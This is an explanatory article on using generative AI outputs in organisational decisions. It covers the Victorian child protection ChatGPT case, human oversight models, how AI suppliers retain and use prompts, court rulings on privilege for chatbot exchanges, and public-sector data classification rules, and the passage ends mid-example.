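# Using AI outputs in human decisions: what information to share and who answers for the results

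## What has to be settled when people use AI in decisions?

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to draft reports, summarise files, score applications and recommend actions. An employee or a connected system gives the tool an input, such as a typed prompt, a case file or access to a mailbox. The tool returns an output, such as a text, a score or a draft decision, and a person uses it to help make the decision. Data protection law and liability law each govern part of this practice, and the organisation's own policy governs much of the rest. A case from the Australian state of Victoria involved all three.

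### The Victorian child protection case

Around September 2023, a child protection worker at Victoria's Department of Families, Fairness and Housing used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help write a Protection Application Report. The Children's Court uses these reports to decide whether a child needs protection and what order to make. In this case, the court had already removed a young child from the parents' care under interim orders. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court.

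About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a lawyer for the department read the report, noticed odd language and a weak risk assessment, and suspected that ChatGPT had been used. The department investigated, withdrew the report, filed a replacement and told the people affected. In December 2023 it also notified the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC). OVIC published its findings in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

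In the most serious error, the court report listed the child's doll among the family's strengths, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" with which the parents supported the child's development, although an earlier part of the report recorded that the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. The department told OVIC that the wording also described the adults too favourably and reduced violent and sexual behaviour to "alleged misconduct". Anyone relying on the assessment would have thought the child safer with the parents than the facts suggested, and might have intervened too weakly. The errors did not change any decision by the department or the court.

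It is less clear what the worker typed into ChatGPT. The worker admitted using the tool to save time and to present work more professionally, but denied entering personal information and claimed to have removed names. Neither the department nor the regulator could check, because an employer's browsing logs record visits to the ChatGPT website but not what is typed there. OVIC concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that names and risk-assessment details about the child, the parents and a carer had gone to OpenAI, an overseas company. It reasoned that names appeared throughout the passages that showed signs of ChatGPT use, and that a worker trying to save time was unlikely to remove every name and put it back afterwards. Colleagues also said that the worker had entered client names when showing them the tool. The inference is reasonable, though the department's Secretary, its most senior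 official, replied that nobody could definitively confirm it.

The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. The count is rough because the reviewers often could not tell the tool's writing from ordinary poor practice. Access logs showed that nearly 900 of about 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. Ten of them replied when the chief information officer emailed to ask what they used it for.

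OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both of its duties under Victorian law to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. The department pointed to its acceptable-use policy, its online courses on privacy and security, and three briefings for managers that had mentioned generative AI. OVIC considered this material too general to teach staff how to handle a new kind of tool. Front-line staff had received no training on generative AI, and nothing blocked their access to it. The department issued specific guidance in October 2023, after the incident, but had almost no way to check whether staff followed it.

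A compliance notice of September 2024 required the department to tell child protection staff not to use such tools for official work, block fifteen named services, keep scanning for similar ones and block Microsoft 365 Copilot. The department also had to notify the regulator of each step and report four times on how well the measures worked. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, and disobeying the notice would have been a criminal offence. When OVIC announced the findings, the commissioner, Sean Morrison, said that some uses of generative AI may be beneficial but that with such sensitive information the privacy risks were "simply too great".

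### Inputs, outputs and answerability

An organisation that wants to avoid a repeat has to settle what information may go into the tool, how staff may use its output, and who answers when the result is wrong. Settling one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if the worker really had removed every name, they would still have put ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about a family before a court, which OVIC treated as a problem regardless of what information had been entered.

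An agency can correct a bad AI recommendation and still have breached someone's privacy. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) describes an invented case in which an employee relies wholly on a public chatbot to recommend that a prisoner be refused parole. The supervisor notices the flawed reasoning and rewrites the report, but this does not undo the breach, because the prisoner's information has already reached the chatbot's supplier.

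The block in the Victorian notice covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is an enterprise tool, meaning it runs under a contract that limits what the supplier may do with inputs. A consumer tool runs on a personal or free account. If leakage had been the only concern, moving staff to an enterprise tool would probably have been enough. The Secretary accepted that even a secure, approved tool puts accuracy at risk when staff do not check its outputs properly.

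How much checking an output needs depends partly on how close it is to the final action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In Victoria, ChatGPT's text fed into a recommendation, and a court still had to decide. But the court had to work from the assessment it was given, so text the worker may have seen as drafting help became part of the case about a child's safety. Under OVIC's 2026 guidance, public bodies should not use publicly available tools to formulate decisions, or even to carry out assessments, that may have consequences for individuals.

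The New Zealand government's *Accountability, responsibility and GenAI* (Digital.govt.nz) sets a general standard for public servants, telling them to understand the data they give a tool and to "understand, check and agree with the outputs". Agreeing requires more than checking, because a person can check a summary for wrong dates and still have no view on whether its judgment is sound.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, and OVIC acknowledged that tools better able to handle context could change its assessment of the risk. But more accurate output would not change where the input goes or who must answer for the remaining errors.

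### The parties and their names

Four parties recur in these cases. The supplier develops an AI system or provides it to others. The user organisation uses the system in its own work. The reviewer is the person who sees an output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The affected person is the person the decision concerns or harms.

Legal texts use different names for these parties, and "provider" means different things in different texts. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the "deployer". Japan divides the supplier's role in two. An "AI developer" builds AI systems, and an "AI provider" builds them into a product or service for others. The *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil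 Liability* (2026), from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), and the *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, both make this distinction. A Japanese "AI provider" may therefore be a firm that has never trained a model. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

| Role | EU AI Act | Japanese texts | Victorian case |
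|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Provider | AI developer; AI provider | OpenAI |
| User organisation | Deployer | AI business user | The department |
| Reviewer | Person assigned to human oversight (high-risk systems) | No separate name | The worker, then the team manager |
| Affected person | Affected person | Third party; non-business user | The child, the parents and the carer |

The Japanese terms for the affected person differ in scope. METI uses "third party" for someone who suffers damage and often has no contract with any of the businesses involved. The guidelines use "non-business users" for both people who use AI privately and people who don't use it but may suffer damage from it. The guidelines have no term for the reviewer, because they assign roles to businesses or to departments within them. An employee who accepts a bad output counts as part of the AI business user.

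### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Answering for a decision can mean being morally responsible, accountable or liable for it. A person is morally responsible if they deserve blame, which usually depends on what they knew or should have known and what they could control. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty.

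These fell on different parties in Victoria. The worker is the obvious person to blame for passing on a paragraph that a careful reading would have stopped, and the manager who signed the report shares the blame. But that blame is limited because the department had never trained front-line staff on such tools. The worker resigned, and the Secretary, Peta McCannon, had to account for what happened. In a letter of 18 September 2024, McCannon accepted that the department should have done more to secure accurate data and protect it. The legal burden lay on the department as a body, which had to carry out the six actions in the notice or risk a fine. None of those actions was a payment to the family.

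The Secretary's letter also illustrates why accountability needs an outside party who can test the explanation. In the letter, the Secretary asserted that the investigation had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC rejected this in the published report because it had found such use in a child protection case before a court.

Blame and liability don't always go together. Under Japan's ordinary negligence rule, as METI sets it out, a person is liable if they could have foreseen the damage and breached a duty to avoid it, and the breach caused actual damage to a legally protected interest. A careless reviewer whose mistake a colleague catches in time may therefore deserve blame but owe no compensation. By contrast, under Japan's Product Liability Act, which covers physical goods, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was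 not negligent.

### Humans in, on and over the loop

Organisations often respond to worries about AI by promising to keep a human involved, but this can mean quite different arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. A human over the loop has authority over the whole system and decides whether to use it, for what purpose and when to stop. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) calls this authority "human in command".

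Kandikatla and Radeljić take their examples from clinical trials. With a human in the loop, an AI system screens patients for a trial and a researcher confirms its selections. With a human on the loop, a system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes a case to a person when the codes conflict or the effect may be serious after all. Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve monitoring alone for low risks and want active involvement where risks are medium or high, but they concede that review takes time and that the delay may matter in a medical emergency. The arrangements are not always clearly distinct. In their example of human in command, a researcher approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions about safety in a trial, which looks much like a human in the loop.

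Official usage is even looser. Digital.govt.nz uses "human-in-the-loop" for any human oversight of generative AI use. An organisation that claims to have a human in the loop may mean only that someone monitors how it uses AI, so it helps to ask whether a named person must approve each output.

The Victorian department had two people in the loop, and neither caught the passage about the doll. It had nobody on the loop, because the department could not see prompts or outputs. Over the loop, it had no specific rule at the time on when staff could use such tools, and the regulator eventually banned them in child protection. More reviewers might not have helped, because people tend to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias. Kandikatla and Radeljić also warn that adding a person to the process does not settle who is accountable,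 and may leave that person with the blame for a failure that began in the system.

### What generative tools changed

Officials, banks and hospitals relied on computer-generated scores long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A scoring system typically takes a fixed set of fields and returns a number, and the organisation has to buy or build it first. Generative tools return fluent prose, which can read like a professional's considered opinion. OVIC observed that people more easily overlook a mistake when an answer sounds convincing and authoritative.

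Such prose can also contain opinions that nobody held. In another scenario from OVIC's 2026 guidance, a teacher enters notes about a student and asks a chatbot to write an email to the parents. The teacher dislikes the tone and generates the email again from the same notes, but the new version also gives a different opinion of the student. Victorian privacy rules treat the generated opinion as newly collected personal information, so the school has to be able to justify having it.

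The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and METI describe a "democratization of AI", in which many people can now use it for many purposes simply through dialogue. Employees can therefore start using AI without a purchase, a risk assessment or a decision by anyone in charge. People on the Victorian worker's team had known about the habit for three or four months, possibly longer, before the lawyer read the report.

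A public chatbot sends whatever users enter to its supplier, whereas a scoring system on an organisation's own computers keeps its inputs there. OVIC warns that the supplier is likely to store the information outside Victoria and may keep it indefinitely. Some tools let users opt out of having their inputs used for training, but OVIC's concern about disclosure remains because the supplier still receives the information.

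## What happens to information given to an AI tool?

An AI supplier receives everything a user enters, but what happens to it depends on the account and its settings. For example, if a housing officer attaches a tenant's medical letter to a prompt and asks for a summary, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, both treat the letter differently on a personal account than on one the officer's employer has under contract.

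### Transmission and processing

The officer's computer encrypts the letter before sending it, so an eavesdropper on the network cannot read it. The supplier then has to decrypt it, because a model cannot summarise encrypted text. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company also encrypts business data in storage, and customers can arrange to control the encryption keys.

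The model runs on computers that belong to the supplier or to a cloud company, often abroad. OpenAI keeps consumer content on its own and its service providers' systems "in the US and around the world". Eligible business customers can store content in one of ten places, including Australia, Japan and the UK, but OpenAI offers regional processing only in the United States and Europe. An Australian agency could therefore store the tenant's letter in Australia and still send it overseas whenever the model processes it.

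### Retention, review and training

The chat, with the letter attached, normally stays in the account until somebody deletes it. The main sources for the retention rules are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and, for business customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Guidance from both companies gives the shortest retention periods that enterprise customers can set.

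| | Personal ChatGPT | ChatGPT Enterprise | Personal Claude | Claude Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until deletion, or for a period the owner sets (at least 90 days) | Until the user deletes it | Until deletion, or for a period the owner sets (at least 30 days) |
| Supplier's copy after deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
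| Reasons for keeping it longer | Security or legal duties | Security or legal duties | Legal duties; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat | Legal duties; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
| Use in training | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the organisation opts in | If the user allows it | No, unless the organisation joins a partner programme |

Deleting the chat may not delete the letter, because ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately in the user's library. The file stays there unless the user ticks a box to delete it with the chat or removes it manually. If the officer clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in Claude, Anthropic keeps a separate copy of the associated data for five years, on business as well as personal accounts.

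Organisations that build their own software on a model usually access it through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Both suppliers normally delete API inputs and outputs within about 30 days. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the supplier stores neither.

Since 9 June 2026, a zero-retention agreement has not automatically covered Anthropic's strongest models. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps these models' inputs and outputs for 30 days, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Its reason is that some attacks show up only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By November 2026 the rule applied to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Covered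 Models*. Eligible organisations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work while Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers hold the monitoring data themselves. Others have to accept the 30 days or stay on older models. An organisation that approved a tool because it stored nothing therefore has to check the retention terms again when it changes models.

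People at the supplier can read some chats. On personal accounts, authorised OpenAI staff and outside service providers may read chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, give support, handle legal matters or improve the models. If a user opts out of training, they may still read that user's chats for all of these reasons except improving the models. OpenAI asks consumers not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used".

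OpenAI staff can access ChatGPT Enterprise conversations on narrower grounds. According to Usercentrics, which sells privacy-compliance software, they can do so to resolve incidents, recover a conversation with the user's permission, or meet legal requirements. Anthropic staff have no access by default to the data the company retains from its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can read a chat in certain cases, such as when safety systems flag it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

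Anthropic began training on personal Claude chats when it changed its terms in 2025. It gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow this, and extended retention to five years for those who agreed (Anthropic, 2025). Users who later change their minds can stop future use of their data, but it stays in models already trained and in training runs under way.

Such a choice protects only people who know they have it. Four Canadian privacy regulators found that many ChatGPT users did not know that OpenAI collected their data and trained on it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. The finding concerned early models, which OpenAI has since retired. OpenAI has promised to warn signed-out users of ChatGPT's website, before their first prompt, that it may review their chats and train on them.

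### Tools connected to mail and files

The housing officer chose which letter to attach, but an assistant connected to an organisation's mail and files retrieves material itself, and the user may not know in advance what it will find. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* explains that staff can also set up tasks that start when an event occurs in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, without anyone typing a prompt. An incoming e-mail can then become an input before its recipient has read it.

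These tasks run with the employee's own access rights, which in many organisations are far broader than anyone intended. A salary list may sit for years in a shared folder with the wrong permissions, causing no harm because nobody knows it is there. An employee who asks the assistant about typical salaries in the department could then receive figures from that list without having looked for it.

An assistant can also combine records that reveal little separately. A colleague's calendar might show an appointment every Thursday, a message might mention reduced hours, and an invoice might name a clinic. An employee using the assistant may have had a legitimate reason to see each record, but would hardly have searched three systems to work out that the colleague was ill. An enterprise contract offers little protection here, because the information can reach the wrong person without leaving the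 organisation. OpenAI leaves business customers to decide which internal sources to connect, so they have to check permissions first.

Disconnecting a data source later doesn't undo the exposure. OpenAI warns that a chat that has already used data from a connected app keeps that data until the user deletes the chat.

### How the information can cause harm

If the officer had no authority to share the letter, the harm begins as soon as the letter reaches the supplier, as in the Victorian case. An enterprise contract can change this by making the supplier act for the organisation using the tool. Under Anthropic's business terms, for example, the customer is the "controller", which decides how Anthropic may use the data, and Anthropic is the "processor", which handles it on the customer's instructions.

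Information used in training can cause harm much later, because language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data and can reproduce them for a stranger who enters a suitable prompt. The Canadian regulators acknowledged that OpenAI has reduced this risk by masking names, phone numbers and similar details in public and licensed data before training. The chance that a model will reproduce a single letter from a single chat is probably small, but the person affected has almost no way to find out whether it has happened.

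A supplier can also expose stored chats through a break-in or a badly designed feature. In *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle*, published on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, Mehammer (2026) reported that in July 2026 people could find Claude chats through web searches after users had shared them. Norway's data protection authority thought that Anthropic should have foreseen the risk. Many people who send a link to a colleague do not expect a search engine to pick it up. Links from a ChatGPT Business account open only for members of the same workspace, which prevents this accident.

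Employees may not realise that people in their own organisation can sometimes read their chats. In ChatGPT Business, colleagues cannot see each other's chats automatically, and usage statistics do not show administrators the text. But workspace owners can export a member's data where that option is available. Anthropic's business customers can also access and export their users' conversations. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that OpenAI broadened administrators' powers on 28 May 2026 so that they could view, export and delete staff conversations. Such access would have helped the Victorian department's investigation. It also means that an employer may be able to read what an employee asks the office chatbot about an illness or a grievance.

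### Chats as evidence in court

Courts can make an AI company keep chats that users have deleted. In 2025, The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI over copyright obtained an order that stopped the company from deleting ChatGPT and API content. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025), OpenAI's chief operating officer, called the demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's promises to users.

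The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers. It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu plan for schools and universities, or API customers with zero data retention. A small firm on the Team plan was therefore affected, even though it had paid for a workplace product. The general duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI continued to store some data from April to September of that year. Lightcap wrote in October that the company would not hand that data to anyone "at this time".

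Governments can demand chats too. Under a policy in force since 1 January 2026, OpenAI gives them user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury.

The best-known ruling so far concerned copies that investigators took from the user. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena and learning that he was the target of the investigation. He entered some information he had learned from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them. In November 2025 FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. Deleting the exchanges from Anthropic's servers would not have kept these documents from the government.

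Heppner argued that the documents were privileged, meaning that the prosecution could not read them. Judge Jed Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. The ruling appeared to be the first in the United States on whether a user's exchanges with a public AI tool have this protection. Attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that they keep confidential and that serve to obtain or provide legal advice. Rakoff found that the documents failed at least two of these three conditions:

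- **A lawyer.** Claude is not one, and for Rakoff this alone settled the claim. Some commentators had compared entering a prompt to typing in an online word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't create privilege either, and that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who owes duties to the client.
- **Confidentiality.** Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected inputs and outputs, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Rakoff also cited an order of 5 January 2026 in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The court there had found that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations that they voluntarily disclose to a public chatbot and that its supplier keeps in the normal course of business.
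- **Legal advice.** Rakoff thought this a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers maintained that he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But they had not told him to do so. What mattered was therefore whether he sought legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any.

Sharing the documents with the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. Rakoff added that when Heppner entered what the lawyers had told him into Claude, he gave up any privilege in that information.

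Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as protecting a lawyer's thinking, and found that Heppner's lawyers had not requested the reports and that the reports did not reflect their strategy at the time. He openly disagreed with an earlier decision in the same district that had protected material a client prepared without a lawyer's direction.

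The ruling leaves open whether privilege could apply in other circumstances. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, Claude might arguably have acted like a trained professional working as the lawyer's agent, and privilege can cover communications with such an agent. He did not address enterprise tools. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that contracts forbidding training and limiting disclosure could change the result, particularly when a lawyer directs the use. Such a contract would answer the objection about confidentiality, but it would probably not be enough on its own, because an employee who consulted an enterprise chatbot on their own initiative would still not have been talking to a lawyer.

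On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced the decision in court, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti (2026) in Michigan ruled the other way on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment case, and the companies she was suing demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Patti refused because the companies had filed their request after the deadline and were not entitled to see the material. He also found that the work product doctrine would have protected it anyway, because a person without a lawyer can claim that protection for their own preparation.

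The companies argued that Warner had lost work product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that a litigant loses it only by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to get the material to an opponent. Patti wrote that generative AI programs "are tools, not persons", even if they have administrators in the background. Patti agreed with Warner that accepting the companies' theory would destroy the protection in nearly every modern drafting environment. There was also no evidence that Warner had uploaded documents the court had ordered the parties to keep confidential.

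The two results are easier to reconcile than the judges' descriptions of chatbots. Disclosure to an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege but does not by itself end work product protection, and Warner, unlike Heppner, had no lawyer whose direction could matter. The law firm Perkins Coie therefore reads both decisions as applications of existing doctrine. But Rakoff treated entering information into Claude as sharing it with a third party, while Patti treated ChatGPT as a tool. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere. Until higher courts settle the question, a manager who asks a chatbot how to answer a threatened lawsuit before calling the company's lawyers risks creating a document that the other side can read.

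### How often staff disclose information

Denmark has one of the few official counts. From the start of 2024 to October 2026, its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, received at least 77 notifications about public employees sharing citizens' personal information with AI services. Of these, 49 came in 2026, a monthly rate roughly four times that of the two previous years. The broadcaster TV 2 obtained the figures through a public records request, and B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) reported them on 2 December. The information included names, national identity numbers and health details. In one case, an employee of an after-school club gave ChatGPT photographs of the children to make "funny football pictures" for the World Cup.

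The true number is almost certainly higher, because a disclosure is counted only if someone notices and reports it. The number may have risen because more employees are entering personal information, or because organisations are getting better at finding out. The figures also don't include how many public employees use AI, so they don't show what share of those employees break the rules.

The cases Datatilsynet describes involve ordinary office habits, such as uploading a document or pasting text from one. Some employees used tools their employer had forbidden, while others entered personal information into permitted tools against internal rules. An employee of the Danish prison service broke such rules by entering details of several inmates into ChatGPT, according to Computerworld's *Brød retningslinjer* (2026).

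Most of the organisations that notified Datatilsynet already had guidelines and had tried to make staff aware of them. Datatilsynet's *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (1 December 2026), which covers private companies and public bodies, concludes that such measures are often not enough. The notifications show that many employees enter personal information into AI tools despite the guidelines. They do not prove that guidelines have no effect, because organisations with clear rules may be more likely to recognise and report a breach.

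Datatilsynet now wants organisations that handle a lot of personal information to add technical barriers where possible, and to test whether their measures work, for example by logging AI use and making spot checks. It repeated this after examining the use of AI in the municipality of Kerteminde, which had made only one AI tool generally accessible on its computers and told staff not to use it for personal information or for deciding cases. Datatilsynet closed the case without further action, but stressed that instructions and prohibitions alone will generally not protect the people whose information is at risk.

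## How should an organisation decide what staff may share?

Technical barriers, which Datatilsynet now wants alongside instructions, can only enforce a rule that the organisation has already made. To make that rule, many public bodies sort information by how sensitive it is and tools by who controls them, then decide which combinations to allow. The State of Oregon, for example, limits Microsoft Copilot and similar tools to two levels of its data classification, "Published" and "Limited".

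### Sorting data and tools

The UK's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) puts its default rules in a single table. OFFICIAL is the lowest of the UK government's security classifications and covers most of its everyday work. OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marks information at that level that would do more damage if it leaked. Defra's *Using data with AI* sets these classifications, and personal data, against three types of tool:

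| Data | Consumer tool | Enterprise tool on a Defra account | Model hosted by Defra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public or open | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| OFFICIAL | Allowed "with privacy settings on" | Allowed | Allowed |
| OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
| Personal data | Barred | Allowed only after a DPIA | Barred |
| SECRET | Barred | Barred | Barred |

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written study of the risks that a planned use of personal data poses to the people concerned. Staff use their work account to access enterprise tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Defra-hosted models run on infrastructure that the department controls. The entries for these models are stricter than Copilot's because staff must talk to the department's AI team before using them for sensitive or personal data.

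"With privacy settings on" means the user has turned off both model training and chat history. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must be complete and signed off before any processing begins. It applies only to services that Defra builds to process personal data, so it does not allow an employee to paste a letter into Copilot. For everyday work, Defra's *Keeping data safe* tells staff to remove all personal data from anything they put into an AI tool, and calls this "non-negotiable". The rule also covers screenshots, log files and source code, whose test data may contain real names.

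The table is also limited to laptops and virtual desktops that Defra manages. On any other device, staff may use approved tools with public or OFFICIAL information, but may never enter OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE content or personal data.

A document can fall into two rows. For example, a routine OFFICIAL e-mail may contain a farmer's name and phone number. The stricter row then has to apply, or the rule on removing personal data would have no effect. That rule works better for pasted text than for connected tools, because if Copilot searches an employee's mailbox, it uses messages from which nobody has removed the names.

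### Where the Australian rules differ

Australian governments use the same method but allow different combinations. The table compares Defra's rules with the federal government's guidance for all its staff, the internal guidance of the federal Department of Finance, and OVIC's position for Victoria.

| | Defra | Australian federal guidance | Department of Finance | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
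| Unpublished routine information in a public tool | Yes, with training and chat history off | Yes, if the agency's own policy allows it | Yes, if it is not sensitive | No, unless approved for public release |
| Personal information in a public tool | No | No | No | No |
| Personal information in an enterprise tool | Only in a service built for it, after a DPIA | Each agency decides | In Copilot's "work mode", after a privacy check | Separate guidance applies |

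The first row affects ordinary work. Suppose an employee wants the free version of ChatGPT to tidy up the agenda for an internal training day. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* lets a federal employee enter the agenda, because it allows OFFICIAL information and bars only OFFICIAL: Sensitive and above. A Victorian employee may do so only if someone has approved the agenda for release. OVIC also expects public bodies to notify it when unreleased information has gone into a public tool, even if the information is not personal.

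In October 2025, the federal government replaced its more cautious interim advice with guidance that encourages controlled access, according to the law firm analysis Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*. The choice of supplier is still restricted. iTnews' *Home Affairs to unleash AI on sensitive government data* explains that agencies can use certified hosting companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and other suppliers that have passed a check for foreign ownership and influence. Other suppliers need further vetting.

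The federal guidance also tells staff to assume that anything they enter into a public tool could become public. Taken literally, this would limit them to information the agency was willing to publish, which is close to Victoria's rule. Scotland's government gives its civil servants a similar test. They should share only what they would be happy to share with a member of the public, according to *Scottish civil servants told not to discuss policy with ChatGPT* (Villegas, 2025). The federal government still accepts a small risk with routine information, partly because it wants staff to learn by using the tools. Its rule is harder to apply because staff must first classify a document correctly, while a Victorian employee only has to know whether the information is already public or approved for release.

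All four sets of rules bar personal information from public tools, but they differ on enterprise tools. Defra wants everyday prompts free of personal data even in Copilot. The Department of Finance lets staff ask to use personal information. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, the department's April 2026 guidance requires staff to first complete a Privacy Impact Threshold Assessment, a short check on a project's privacy risks, and consult the Privacy Team. The March version relied on the department's general register of AI uses instead. Sensitive and protected material still needs a registered use.

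The permission depends on a setting as well as the product. In "work mode", the full version of Copilot operates inside the department's own systems, while in "web mode" it falls under the same limits as ChatGPT. The Department of Finance's older *Guidance on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)* explains that users of the Edge browser can switch between the two. An employee can therefore break the rule without changing tools.

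Under the Department of Finance's guidance, staff must also confirm that the people concerned have been told the department may use AI on their information. This condition may be the hardest to meet for old case files, because the people in them supplied their details before such notices existed.

### The data protection reasoning

Personal data needs its own row because data protection law sets conditions on using it, even when its security classification is low. In Europe, the main conditions come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU. EU institutions follow a parallel regulation, which the European Data Protection Supervisor applies to these tools in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025).

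An organisation first needs a lawful basis, which is a legal ground for using personal data. Public bodies usually rely on the tasks that the law gives them. Consent rarely works for them, because a person who needs a benefit can hardly refuse. Health data and other especially sensitive types need an additional justification. *Ten-step practical AI guidance*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, advises organisations to record their lawful basis, because the regulator will often ask for this first if it has concerns.

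Purpose limitation means that an organisation may not reuse data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Data minimisation limits the data to what that purpose requires. In an invented case from OVIC, a hiring manager gives a public chatbot the CVs, interview notes and reference reports of five candidates and asks for six paragraphs recommending one of them. Staff at the chatbot's supplier later read the material to improve the model. The candidates had supplied their details for a job application, and product development is a different purpose. The manager also entered far more than the task needed, since recommending one candidate should not require the other four candidates' references.

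A supplier that uses prompts to improve its own product is a controller for that use, even if it otherwise acts as a processor. The organisation has then disclosed the data to another controller, and it needs a lawful basis for the disclosure as well as for its own use of the data. Organisations should therefore record the supplier's role for each operation, as a summary in A&O Shearman's *Parliament publishes study on interplay between AI Act and digital frameworks* recommends for EU institutions.

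The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when processing is likely to create a high risk for individuals. The Guernsey regulator gives as examples automated decisions that affect people, large-scale or especially sensitive data, and profiling or scoring. The assessment must be done before processing starts, and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) warns in *Governance and accountability in AI* that starting without one may breach Article 35 of the UK GDPR. In its guide *The ICO's updated guidance on AI and data protection*, the law firm Clarkslegal says the assessment should cover, among other things, how the organisation will collect, store and use the data, how sensitive the data are, the intended outcome for individuals, and whether a less risky alternative would do.

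Defra's matrix requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for any service that processes personal data, whereas the law requires one only when the risk is likely to be high. Staff therefore don't have to judge the risk themselves, but harmless projects are delayed. Defra allows for this by noting that a particular use may need more or fewer controls than the default.

### Duties of confidence

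Lawyers and clinicians also owe duties of confidence, which apply even where privacy law allows sharing and can cover information that privacy law does not. A company's plan to buy a competitor may contain no personal data, but the company's lawyer still must not reveal it without authority. A British doctor's duty to a patient continues after the patient dies, even though the GDPR does not protect the dead.

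Even with a lawful basis or a completed data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a lawyer has to consider whether the client has agreed to their papers being given to an AI supplier and whether the contract keeps those papers confidential. After the *Heppner* ruling, a lawyer who entered a client's documents into a consumer chatbot would risk a dispute over privilege as well as a breach of duty.

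Hospitals also have their own contracts and policies, which often forbid researchers to send clinical notes to a model hosted by an outside company, as *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) points out. The toolkit it describes runs its model locally, so the notes never have to leave the hospital.

### Example: summarising an appeal file

Suppose a caseworker at an agency with Defra's rules is preparing a hearing about a disability grant. The appeal arrived six weeks late. The 240-page file contains the application, letters from two hospital consultants, a neighbour's statement and advice from the agency's lawyers. The caseworker would like an AI tool to summarise it.

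The caseworker has to classify the file before choosing a tool. The file should take the marking of its most sensitive document, probably OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE because of the medical letters and the legal advice. If the marking is unclear, Defra tells staff to ask the information asset owner, who is responsible for that set of data, and wait for the answer. The file also contains personal data about the appellant, the neighbour, the consultants and anyone else they mention.

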